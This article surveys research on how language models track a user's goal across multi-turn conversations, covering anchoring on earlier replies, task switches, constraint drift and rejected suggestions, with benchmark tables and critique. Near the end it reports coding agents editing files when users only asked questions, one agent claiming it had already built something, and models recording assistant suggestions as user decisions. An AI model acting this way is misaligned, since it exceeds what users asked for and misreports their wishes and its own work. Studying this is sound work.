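### Length or content

Removing replies also shortens the transcript, which might help by itself. To check, the same researchers took 264 of the conversations and replaced each reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to match the original's word count. Scores rose by 6.8 points with this long filler and by 6.9 with a single "Acknowledged". So in these conversations, the content of the old replies lowered scores, and their length hardly mattered.

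Huang and colleagues got a similar result with real chats. They had a language model check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies, and it flagged about 14%. A flagged reply might follow an earlier assumption instead of the user's latest instruction, or repeat a made-up fact. The three main categories contained 96 flagged cases. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies in these cases with Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again, all 96 problems disappeared.

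This is less conclusive than it sounds, because an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there, and some of the 96 would probably have gone away on a second try even with the original history. However, in one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text". It treated the filler as its own work, which suggests that a model may give special weight to whatever appears in the assistant's turns.

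Old replies also do more harm when they contain more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers controlled the share of errors in a model's past replies over hundred-turn conversations. The more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, so length did some harm as well. Larger models were just as vulnerable to their own past errors.

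### When earlier replies help

Correct replies may help the model even if wrong ones do harm, which could explain why removing replies lowered the scores on code. When a half-finished program is right so far, the model can add to it instead of writing it all again.

In ordinary chats, the user's next message may also make no sense without the previous reply. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user who had asked for references then wrote "The second one is not working." The model needs its own list to identify the reference. On follow-up requests like this, a judge model generally preferred the answers GPT-5.2 wrote with the full history, and those written without its old replies won only about 30% of comparisons. Both kinds of answer did about equally well on new requests that stood by themselves, which made up 36% of user turns.

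Keeping a little of each reply may be enough. In the same study, replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result for a task in which models look for contradictions between a user's requirements. Keeping the beginning and end of each reply was the best compromise, and keeping the full text gave no further benefit.

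*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested which replies are useful to remove by replacing them one at a time. The test used 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies. In 64% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements raised the final score. On average, 32% of replacements helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm.

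The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of harmful replies. Every conversation had started from a poor result and got about six tries, so some would have improved by luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

Replacing early replies helped only slightly more than replacing later ones (a weak correlation of −0.14). If most failures began with a premature first answer, the difference should have been much larger, especially since the model rewrites everything that follows a replaced reply. Harmful replies seem to occur throughout these conversations.

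### Holding on to a first interpretation

A model can also anchor on an interpretation of the request that it never states. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help polishing a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. When the user says the memo explains why a software release failed, the assistant adds the causes but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

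Researchers gave two Gemini models the same facts in different orders to test whether order matters. Each figure is the percentage of tasks the model completed successfully.

| Model | Complete request | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 55.4 | 45.7 |

Success was 7 to 10 points lower when the ambiguous request came before the clarification than when the clarification came first. This fits the idea that models commit to an early reading. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models may be sensitive to order for other reasons. Traces of the rejected reading also did not consistently increase when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses, including its own.

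When the ambiguous request came first, coding tasks had about twice as many traces of the wrong reading as writing tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that an assumption is easy to edit out of a piece of writing, whereas in a program it shapes how all the parts fit together. In coding conversations, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but changed their behaviour only 86.4% of the time. Old code can therefore be a useful starting point or a source of errors, depending on whether its assumptions still hold.

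If editing an old answer is the problem, telling the model to start again should help. In a small test, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the earlier interpretation disappeared. Almost three-quarters of the attempts still failed, so most failures in these tasks must have had another cause.

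## When the user changes a detail or switches task

In the 2025 experiment, the user wants the same thing throughout, and each message only adds information. Real users also change their minds, or finish one task and start another that builds on it. In July 2026, Tack and colleagues published an experiment that includes both kinds of change and still scores models against an existing answer key.

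### Reveals, revisions and switches

Tack and colleagues write the user's intent at turn t as

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ)

Here fₜ is the task, Cₜ its details, Cₜʳᵉᵛ the details revealed so far and yₜ the correct answer. Suppose a user has asked for a restaurant in New York. Her next message could change the state in three ways.

| Change | Restaurant example | In the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | She mentions that she is vegan | f and C stay the same, and Cʳᵉᵛ grows |
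| Revision | She wants Brooklyn instead of New York | f stays the same, and at least one revealed argument gets a new value |
| Switch | She now wants to book a table | f changes, and shared arguments such as the city keep their values |

A task switch requires the most sorting of earlier details, because some carry over to the new task and others belong only to the old one. In one of the database conversations, the user has been asking for a list of customers and then writes "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." This message gives the new task but none of its conditions, so the model must find in the earlier messages that the user means women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov.

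### Building the conversation backwards

If the goal changes during a conversation, the original answer key normally no longer applies. Tack and colleagues avoid this by making the original problem the final state of the conversation and inventing a history that leads up to it, so the original grader can still score the last answer.

One of their source problems asks for the name of an ancient village. The village belongs to a historic landmark that dates from 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet and lies about 35 miles from Santa Fe's airport. The method turns a problem like this into a conversation in four steps:

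1. GPT 5.1 separates the task (name the village) from the three arguments.
2. To create a revision, GPT 5.1 invents a false value, such as 1400 for the date. The user gives this value first and later corrects it to 1350.
3. To create a switch, GPT 5.1 invents an earlier task that shares some of the details, such as finding out how long the landmark's trail is.
4. A program spreads the changes over the turns and writes the user's messages from templates. The user always finishes describing one task before switching to the next.

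GPT 5.1 also checked the results. In one check, it had to reach the same answer to the final problem with and without the details that belonged only to the invented task, because a leftover detail could have made the original answer wrong.

This construction may make revisions easier to handle than they are in real life. The user always replaces an invented value with the one from a published benchmark, so a model that memorized the benchmark in training may be more likely to choose the right value.

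The grader also checks only the last answer, so a model that goes wrong halfway and then recovers gets full marks. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) measured recovery directly by running assistants that use software tools through 2,835 task sequences in which the user's goal shifts partway, and recording how long the assistants took to adapt. They concluded that high accuracy does not guarantee robustness when goals change.

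### Results for nine models

In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, for a total of six changes over up to seven turns. The researchers used 200 primary-school maths problems (GSM8K), 100 database queries (BIRD-SQL), 100 web research questions (BrowseComp+) and 50 repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified). The table gives the percentage correct for a single complete message, then the percentage after six changes.

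| Model | Maths | Databases | Web research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
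| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths results are the most consistent. Every model solves at least 95% of the problems when the request comes in one message, and loses between 16 and 22 points when the goal changes partway through. The losses vary much more on the other tasks, partly because the samples are small. With 100 problems and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about ±10 points, so the three-point losses of GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 on web research could be due to chance. On software, each problem counts for two points.

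Switching on reasoning barely changed GPT 5.1's scores. After six changes, it scored 82% on maths with reasoning and 83% without, and 66% on databases with reasoning and 64% without. The losses were larger on harder problems. When the researchers withheld the expert hints that come with the database questions, GPT 5.5's score fell by a relative 3.6% for complete messages and 9.0% in conversations with changes.

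### The software scores of zero

Three models repaired between 56% and 84% of the software problems when given the request in a single message, but repaired none after the user had made six changes. Tack and colleagues link this to a limit of 100 tool calls per turn, such as searching the files, opening one or running a test. Models like GPT 5.1 used all 100. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and the rest explored the files.

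Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the call limit so readily that the researchers raised it to 200 per turn for them, and these two models then scored 72% and 76%. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 kept the limit of 100 and scored zero. They might have done much better with 200, so their scores are poor evidence about whether they understood what the user wanted. The scores do show that a change of task can make a model start searching again and run out of calls. GPT 5.1 solved 50% of the problems with two reveals and 62% of those with two revisions, but none in any condition that included a switch.

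### Which changes cost the most

The researchers compared the kinds of change by testing GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 with two changes of the same kind, then with mixtures of kinds. Each cell shows GPT 5.1's score first, then GPT 5.5's.

| Changes in the conversation | Maths | Databases | Web research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one complete message) | 98 / 99 | 72 / 80 | 49 / 65 | 72 / 86 |
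| Two reveals | 97 / 96 | 72 / 76 | 45 / 46 | 50 / 80 |
| Two revisions | 96.5 / 97 | 72 / 77 | 47 / 61 | 62 / 90 |
| Two switches | 87 / 87.5 | 59 / 65 | 45 / 62 | 0 / 82 |
| Two revisions and two switches | 82 / 84.5 | 65 / 68 | 33 / 54 | 0 / 80 |
| Two of each | 82 / 80.5 | 66 / 71 | 34 / 57 | 0 / 80 |

On maths and database tasks, two switches lowered scores by 11 to 15 points, and two revisions lowered them by at most three. Tack and colleagues call the switch consistently the hardest change, but the web research results don't support this. On that task, GPT 5.5 lost three points after two switches and 19 after two reveals.

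More changes also don't always mean a lower score. On databases, both models scored six or seven points lower with two switches alone than with all six changes, though a difference of that size on 100 questions may be noise.

On maths, at least, the changes lower scores more than the extra turns do. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when the researchers extended these to seven turns by repeating earlier messages, and 82.0% when they used the extra turns for more changes. This control slightly understates the harm from longer conversations, because a repeated message also restates what the user wants. Chen and colleagues added neutral clarifications that left the task unchanged, and scores fell by a further 4.4 points.

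Switches seem to be difficult partly because of what happens afterwards. In the maths conversations, four models did much better when they had to answer immediately after a switch than when the user revealed or revised something between the switch and the answer. When that happens, a model has to combine details from before the switch with updates from after it.

### Why late details cost so little in this experiment

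With two late details, GPT 5.1 scored one point lower on maths and GPT 5.5 scored three points lower. With 200 problems, these drops are barely distinguishable from no loss. In the 2025 experiment, spreading out the facts of problems from the same collection lowered models' scores by an average of 27 points, and GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. The gap between the experiments is even larger on database questions, with drops of zero and four points here and 52 points in 2025, although the two experiments took those questions from different collections.

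The 2025 experiment cut its instructions into as many pieces as possible. The snowball problem takes five messages, and the first contains no numbers. A conversation with two reveals has only three messages, and the first gives the task and at least one detail, so the model has less to guess. Tack and colleagues found that maths scores fell gradually as they added reveals, which suggests that the number of pieces matters. Laban and Hayashi saw much of the harm with only two pieces, but their instructions were more complex than these maths problems.

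The messages are also worded differently. In the 2026 experiment, a template opens each reveal with a phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention" and each revision with one such as "Wait, I need to correct that". These phrases signal that the model's earlier answer may need to change. The simulated user of 2025 had no set phrases and reworded each piece to fit the conversation. GPT 5.5's 19-point loss from reveals came in the web research conversations, where a language model rewrote the templates to sound more natural. That loss would be consistent with the phrases helping, but GPT 5.1 lost only four points there, and the task is different too.

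Newer models explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the re-test reported by The Decoder found only a modest improvement from GPT-5 onward. That improvement was an average over six tasks, so maths could have improved more.

The difference in scoring makes the conflict harder to explain. The 2025 study counted a correct answer at any turn as a success, whereas Tack and colleagues score only the last answer. Their stricter rule should have produced a larger loss, but they reported a smaller one.

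The most likely explanation is that fewer pieces and clear signals make late details easy for recent models to use. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately. Running GPT 5.5 on the 2025 maths problems, with and without the opening phrases, would be an inexpensive test. Until then, the small drop in scores when details were revealed late in this experiment doesn't show that current models have overcome the problem found in 2025. Even here, GPT 5.1 scored 22 points lower on software when two details came late.

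### Asking the model what the user wants

A model can get the final answer wrong because it misread the goal, or because it read the goal correctly but failed to act on it. To test goal reading separately, Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current intent at the end of each turn in the maths conversations. Another model judged whether each statement matched the real intent. The last column below gives GPT 5.1's final answers from the earlier comparison.

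| Kind of change | Goal correct, one change (%) | Goal correct, two changes (%) | Final answer correct, two changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Revision | 98 | 96 | 96.5 |
| Switch | 89 | 82 | 87 |

After reveals and revisions, GPT 5.1 nearly always identified the goal and nearly always solved the problem. After switches, it did each less often. On these problems, it seems that the model struggles with switches mainly because it fails to work out what the user now wants. If it had known the goal but failed to act on it, it would have solved fewer problems while still identifying the goal nearly every time.

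Oddly, though, after two switches the model answered correctly more often than it identified the goal. This may be because it included a leftover detail from an earlier task when it stated the goal. The judge could mark that statement wrong, but the model could still answer correctly, because the researchers deliberately chose leftover details that don't affect the final answer. The judge may also have made mistakes. It is unclear how the judge scored, since the paper describes a right-or-wrong verdict in one place and a score between 0 and 1 in another.

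The test covers only one model, GPT 5.1, and one task, which is so easy for the model that failures to act are unlikely to show up. Those failures may be more common on harder problems. In a separate test on databases, GPT 5.5 scored lower than when it got the whole request in one message, even when every message after the first restated the correct goal.

### Stating a requirement and still breaking it

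*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found a much wider gap between what models can state and what they do. Kruthof gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. Over six turns, a simulated user kept asking for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component, but never changed the constraints.

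After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that its answer couldn't serve as a reminder in the original. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Kruthof then counted how often a model restated the constraints correctly but wrote a final proposal that stretched or broke at least one.

When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the proposals, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the rates ran from 42.1% to 98.7%. The rates therefore depend heavily on which model is judging, although GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate under both judges, including itself.

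The highest figures overstate how badly the models failed. Of the proposals that the Opus judge counted as failures, 91% had only stretched a constraint. Human raters, who were stricter than that judge, found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single reply. That is still a large increase, and forgetting can't explain it, because the brief was in the transcript and the models could repeat it.

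In this experiment, the user asks for one more component after setting a tight limit on resources, and the two demands are hard to reconcile. A model that adds the component is following the latest message over the earlier one. This may be a poor choice between the demands more than a failure to understand either. A human assistant would probably point out the conflict. For goal attribution, this means that a model can correctly summarize what the user wants and still not follow it in its next reply.

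### Requirements that change over fifty turns

The conversations discussed so far have at most seven turns, but *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The user asks a new everyday question in every turn, while constraints on the form or style of the replies stay in force. The constraints come from real chats and include "Don't use any pronouns". A reply succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint active at that turn.

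The researchers tested eleven models and varied how the constraints arrived. The drops in the table are averages over all models. They are given in the paper as percentages but appear to be percentage points.

| Constraints | Change in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One from the start | Falls by 26 |
| Three from the start | Falls by 38 |
| One at the start, then two more at intervals of five or ten turns | Falls by 63 |
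| One at a time, replaced every five or ten turns | Recovers at each replacement, then falls again |
| Up to three at a time, added or replaced at random | Falls by 27 |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost much less accuracy. It fell by at most 12 points with a single constraint, replacements or the random mixture, and by 25 and 40 points in the two harder conditions. The abstract's smaller figures, such as a drop of just over 11% for a single constraint, fit this model's results rather than the average.

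When the user replaces a constraint, accuracy returns to about its first-turn level, which agrees with the finding that revisions do little harm. However, accuracy then often falls faster than it did after the first turn. The results of Canaverde and colleagues suggest that a revision may do more harm several turns later. The test using maths conversations with two revisions could not detect this, because the model gives its final answer directly after the second revision, while the new value is still in the latest message.

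Adding constraints one by one was the worst condition, but part of its 63-point fall comes from the scoring. The condition starts with one constraint and ends with three, which are harder to satisfy together. The judge model also wrongly failed about 12% of replies that followed a constraint. If such errors are independent, a model that obeys three constraints perfectly would get credit on only about 69% of turns.

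A fairer comparison is with the conversations that have three constraints from the start. When the user adds a constraint every five turns, both conditions have three from turn 11 onwards, but accuracy at that point is already lower where the constraints arrived one at a time, as in the 2025 experiment. Some of the decline over 50 turns may have occurred because the researchers dropped the oldest messages, which could include the constraints, when a conversation became too long for a model. This can't explain the fall in the random mixture, where the user had given every active constraint within the last 15 turns.

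Models also differ greatly in how well they keep up with changes. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of six conversational skills, scores for tracking a changing state ranged from 19.6% to 90.0%, the widest spread of the six. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered constraints well but tracked changes poorly, and the researchers found that it kept using outdated values from its own earlier replies.

Small models have trouble even listing which constraints still apply. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B in which the user adds and withdraws constraints over eight turns. The model followed 89% of the active constraints in the first turn and 65% in the eighth. After the user had changed the constraints, it also acted on withdrawn ones in 11% of turns. When the researchers told it to write out the current constraints before each answer, its list was correct only 0.3% of the time, and it followed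 fewer constraints than it did without this instruction. It left out some constraints and invented others, and its list of withdrawn constraints was always empty.

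## When a rejected suggestion, a hypothetical or an example is treated as the goal

People also mention things they aren't asking for. They suggest a change and then drop it, ask what something would cost if more people came, or name a restaurant only to explain what they like. None of this changes the goal, but the words stay in the transcript next to the real requirements.

Chen and colleagues studied rejected suggestions with Intent-Eval, a benchmark they released in September 2026. They think models confuse what a user has mentioned with what the user currently wants, so a model may follow a suggestion the user rejected because it came up in the conversation. Their results partly support this, though other features of the experiment also lower scores.

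### Four versions of one conversation

The benchmark has 414 tasks from the 2025 experiment: 103 maths problems, 107 database queries, 104 action tasks and 100 programming tasks. The researchers chose one requirement in each task, changed it, and worked out the correct answer to the changed task as well. They made four conversations from each task, which all reveal the details one message at a time and differ only in what the user says after giving the chosen requirement.

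One of these tasks is to work out how much a chef will pay for four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound.

| Version | What the user adds after giving the number of bags | Bags that count | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | Nothing | 4 | $300 |
| Clarification | Asks how the number of bags enters the calculation, then why it matters | 4 | $300 |
| Rejection | Suggests two bags, then says "Ignore that revision" | 4 | $300 |
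| Acceptance | Suggests two bags, then says "Let it change as proposed" | 2 | $150 |

The user then gives the weight and the price. A model that keeps the rejected number calculates 2 × 50 × $1.50 = $150 instead of 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. The rejection doesn't repeat the correct number, so the model has to find it earlier in the conversation.

The clarification version has as many extra messages as the rejection version but never introduces a second number, so the difference between their results is the best estimate of the harm caused by the rejected proposal itself.

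Chen and colleagues also wrote single-message versions. One gives the original task, and another gives the changed task directly. Two more give the original task and then add a last-minute thought, which the user accepts or rejects in the same message.

### Results for eight models

The table gives the average percentage correct.

| What the user says | In one message | Over several messages |
|---|---|---|
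| The original task and nothing else | 91.73 | 55.43 |
| The original task, with two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.00 |
| The original task, with a change proposed and accepted | 85.11 | 49.88 |
| The original task, with a change proposed and rejected | 84.21 | 47.37 |
| The changed task, stated directly | 90.85 | not tested |

Spreading the task over several messages lowers the score by 36.30 points, even without any interruption. That is more than the 27-point average drop in the 2025 experiment, perhaps partly because only the last reply counts here.

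Rejecting a suggestion leaves the task exactly as it was, yet scores fall by another 8.06 points. Accepting one lowers scores by 5.55 points. The changed tasks aren't much harder than the originals, because models score almost as well on them when either is given in one direct message.

But two harmless questions about the requirement are enough to lower the score by 4.43 points. The rejected proposal accounts for only the remaining 3.63 points, so on average the extra conversation does more harm than the proposal itself.

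The average hides large differences between tasks, however. The next table averages the eight models' published scores for each task.

| Task | No interruption | Clarification | Acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Databases | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Actions | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
| Code | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |

Scores are 9 points lower after a rejection than after a clarification on maths tasks, 7 points lower on database tasks, and almost the same on action tasks. On code tasks, they are slightly higher after a rejection. Without code, scores are about 5.5 points lower after a rejection, so the overall figure of 3.63 probably understates the effect on the other tasks.

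On the database tasks, five of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, solve either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks when nothing interrupts the conversation, although all five solve more than 92% when the whole request comes in one message. Because such different models get almost the same score, something in the conversations themselves may be lowering their scores.

### The unexplained drop on code

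Three models account for most of the loss that clarification causes on code. Claude Sonnet 5 falls from 88% to 58%, Gemma 4 26B from 76% to 54%, and a model listed as 3.7-Flash from 99% to 68%. The other five models each change by 5 points or less.

The extra messages can't explain this for 3.7-Flash, because a rejection adds just as many and the model scores 94% after one. The paper's appendix doesn't explain it either, because it examines the errors that follow rejections and acceptances but not those that follow clarifications.

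Chen and colleagues change only one requirement in the code tasks, the name of the function, so their clarifying questions are also about the name. Discussing the name might lead a model to change it, and the grader fails any program that uses a different one. This is a guess at the cause of the failures, and someone would have to read the failed programs to check it.

The choice of requirement also limits what we can conclude from the code results. In one task, the user suggests renaming `intersperse` to `intersperse_revised`, which doesn't change what the function does. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash score at least 85% on code in all four versions of the conversation. These scores show that the two models usually return to the right name, and Chen and colleagues present them as a sign that strong models can be robust. Discarding a rejected change to a program's behavior could be much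 harder, because it may affect many lines of code.

### Whether the rejected content appears in the wrong answers

If models treat rejected suggestions as requirements, the rejected content should appear in their wrong answers. Chen and colleagues looked for it in conversations where a model answered correctly without an interruption but incorrectly after a rejection. They added two small Qwen models for this analysis, for a total of ten models.

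Of the 748 new errors after a rejection, 446 (59.63%) contained the rejected content. After an acceptance, the old requirement no longer applies, but it appeared in 201 of 649 new errors (30.97%). Both rates were higher on maths, at 67.70% after a rejection and 47.94% after an acceptance.

In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, they do 20 tasks each, and the question is how much more Jairus earns. The user suggests paying Jairus $0.90, then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna uses the $0.90 anyway and answers $8 instead of $6.

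Claude Sonnet 5 makes the opposite mistake in a problem about a $2,400 paycheck. Greta puts half into retirement and spends 20% on her car. The user raises the car payment to 21% and confirms the change, but the model still subtracts 20% for the car and reports $720 left over instead of $696.

The 59.63% figure is less clear-cut than these examples because an automatic check searched the whole final reply, including explanations and code comments. If a model wrote that it was ignoring the suggestion and then made an unrelated mistake, the check would still count that error toward the 59.63%. The paper also gives no figure for correct replies, some of which may mention the rejected content too.

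Some of the 748 new errors would probably have appeared by chance in any second run. The ten models' scores imply that about 345 other conversations changed from a wrong answer without an interruption to a right one after a rejection, so the net loss was about 403 conversations. But the 446 errors with rejected content outnumber that net loss, so the confusion could be common enough to explain the whole loss.

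### Several rejections in a row

Chen and colleagues then repeated the interruptions up to four times, using the 372 tasks that allowed four different proposals. Each rejected proposal gave a new value for the same requirement. The scores below are averages for four open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B.

| Number of interruptions | Score with clarifications | Score with rejected proposals |
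|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.58 | 47.58 |
| 1 | 43.95 | 32.19 |
| 2 | 41.53 | 27.08 |
| 3 | 40.12 | 25.87 |
| 4 | 39.45 | 26.81 |

Four rejected proposals lowered the score by 20.77 points, compared with 8.13 for four clarifications. This is the best evidence in the study that rejected proposals do harm beyond making the conversation longer, because the two conversations have the same number of messages at every step. The first rejection accounts for 15.39 of the 20.77 points.

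But these models are more easily misled than most. In the main test, a single rejection lowered the eight models' scores by an average of 8.06 points, about half as much. According to the appendix, repeated rejections also did more harm than repeated clarifications in six other models, including the stronger ones, but the 20.77-point figure can't be assumed to be typical of current assistants.

Scores also don't recover if the conversation continues after the user accepts or rejects a suggestion. Adding four clarifications lowered scores by another 2.72 points after a rejection and 3.50 points after an acceptance. Four clarifications lowered scores even more when nobody had proposed anything, so these further drops don't show that the old suggestion kept causing new errors.

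### The suggestion or the model's reply to it

A rejected number can also reach the final answer through the assistant's own earlier reply. The assistant responds to the suggestion of two bags before the user rejects it, and may well calculate what two bags would cost, which leaves that calculation in the transcript. If the model builds on it later, it is anchoring on its own earlier answer rather than misreading the user.

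The single-message version rules out this possibility because the user makes and withdraws the suggestion before the model writes anything. Scores still fall by 7.52 points, so a rejected suggestion can hurt performance even without an earlier reply from the model.

Most of that loss comes from the two smallest of the eight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which lose about 19 points on average. The other six lose about 3.5 points when the request comes in a single message and 5.9 when it is spread over several. For stronger models, the harm from an explicitly rejected suggestion is therefore fairly small, at least on tasks like these.

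The wording may account for some of the loss. The user in the onion problem says "the chef bought 2 bags of onions", which sounds like a fact, and then asks whether this alternative makes sense. A real person would be more likely to ask about buying two bags and then say "no, keep it at four", which repeats the right number. Nobody has tested whether this clearer refusal would remove the loss.

The experiment also never has the user mention another number without proposing it, for example by saying that the chef bought two bags last week. So it can't show whether models are misled by any mention of another number or only by a proposal.

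### Cancelled requirements in software projects

In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that cancelled requests caused no average loss in performance for coding agents, which are models with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. They took five changes that developers had made to open-source projects and wrote several conversation histories for each. The histories for each change end with the same requirements but reach them by different routes. In one, the user makes a temporary request and then cancels it.

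The agent reads the entire history before it starts work, and each run begins with a fresh copy of the project, so the agent has no earlier code or replies of its own to build on. Wu and colleagues tested seven models, each with two sets of tools, and ran every combination three times.

In one task, a program looks up secrets such as passwords. It must report an error if a required secret is missing, but should return a default value if an optional one is missing. In one version of the conversation, the user first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it with these rules. One agent got the task right when the user stated the rules once, but kept the old behaviour for required secrets when given the longer conversation.

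To find such cases, the researchers looked at 100 sets of runs in which the agent had succeeded with the direct request and counted how often it failed with each of the other histories.

| How the requirements arrive | Average success (%) | Failures in the 100 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once | 78.8 | none, by selection |
| Stated twice | 75.8 | 19 |
| Spread over several messages | 77.7 | 11 |
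| An old rule, then its replacement | 81.1 | 8 |
| A temporary request, then its cancellation | 80.3 | 13 |

Agents did slightly better on average after a cancellation than with the direct request. But in 35 of the 100 sets, the agent failed with at least one of the four other histories. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stable average can hide failures that depend on how the requirements are presented.

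The 35 sets are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent had four chances to fail in each set. If an agent failed one run in ten by chance, it would fail at least one of four runs in 34% of sets (1 − 0.9⁴). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that runs vary by chance, but they don't report how often an agent that succeeds with the direct request fails when given it again. They could probably estimate this from existing runs, because each agent attempted the direct request three times.

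Repetition also caused more failures than cancellation, although repeating a requirement introduces nothing that the agent could wrongly follow. Confusion about which requirements are in effect therefore can't explain all of these failures.

The study also has only five tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the direct request is 63.6% to 89.6%, and an average loss of a few points would be hard to detect. Technical problems such as failed connections and incomplete records removed 276 of the 1,470 planned runs. So the results don't contradict Intent-Eval, but they suggest that a cancelled request needn't cause a large loss when a capable agent sees the whole history before it begins.

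### Questions that become instructions

Intent-Eval tests only one kind of inactive content, a change that the user suggests and then explicitly accepts or rejects. Maya's conversation about the work dinner contains several other kinds. The assistant, not Maya, suggested lunch, she never responded to the suggestion of Marlow's, and the party of twelve came up in a question about cost. A model that handles the onion problem perfectly might still get any of these wrong.

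The closest evidence on how models handle questions comes from coding agents. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one as the user. In one scenario, this simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. The right response was to answer, after looking at the files if necessary.

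Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In the worst case, the user asked why the agent had chosen a certain way of handling failures and whether that would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. In another session, the user asked how feasible an idea was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that the idea was feasible and that it had already built it.

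A language model decided which sessions counted, and its judgements are uncertain. A person who checked ten sessions agreed with it on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't regard as a real change. Lim and Neo weighted this small sample to represent all the sessions and estimated that the person would have agreed with only 55% of the model's flags. The written rule counted any edit, so the rates are correct under that rule, but perhaps half the flagged cases were fairly trivial.

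Some of the questions were also ambiguous. A user who asks whether there is a better way to handle a step may want the agent to make the improvement. In one session, Kimi K3's reasoning described the message as a question that "might be inviting a solution". Kimi K3 then made the edit without asking, though the user could have clarified with one short reply.

Lim and Neo measured whether an agent acts on a question straight away, so none of this shows what happens to a hypothetical later in the conversation. With Maya's question about twelve people, the risk comes one message later, when she asks for the booking. To measure that risk, researchers could add a fifth version to Intent-Eval, in which the user asks what two bags would cost and then carries on with the problem.

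### Suggestions that nobody accepted

Marlow's is a harder case than lunch because Maya never rejects it. Related evidence comes from assistants that keep notes between conversations. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's notes distinguish what the user said from what came from elsewhere.

The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact, preference, decision or rule. In the other, the same content comes from another source, such as a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. Each of seven models then wrote notes on these conversations under seven different sets of instructions.

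On average, the notes gave content the user had not adopted more authority than it had in 17.8% of cases, for example by recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. They included the content and made its status clear in another 8.2%, and left it out in the remaining 74.0%. So when models wrote the content down, they misrepresented its status about two times out of three.

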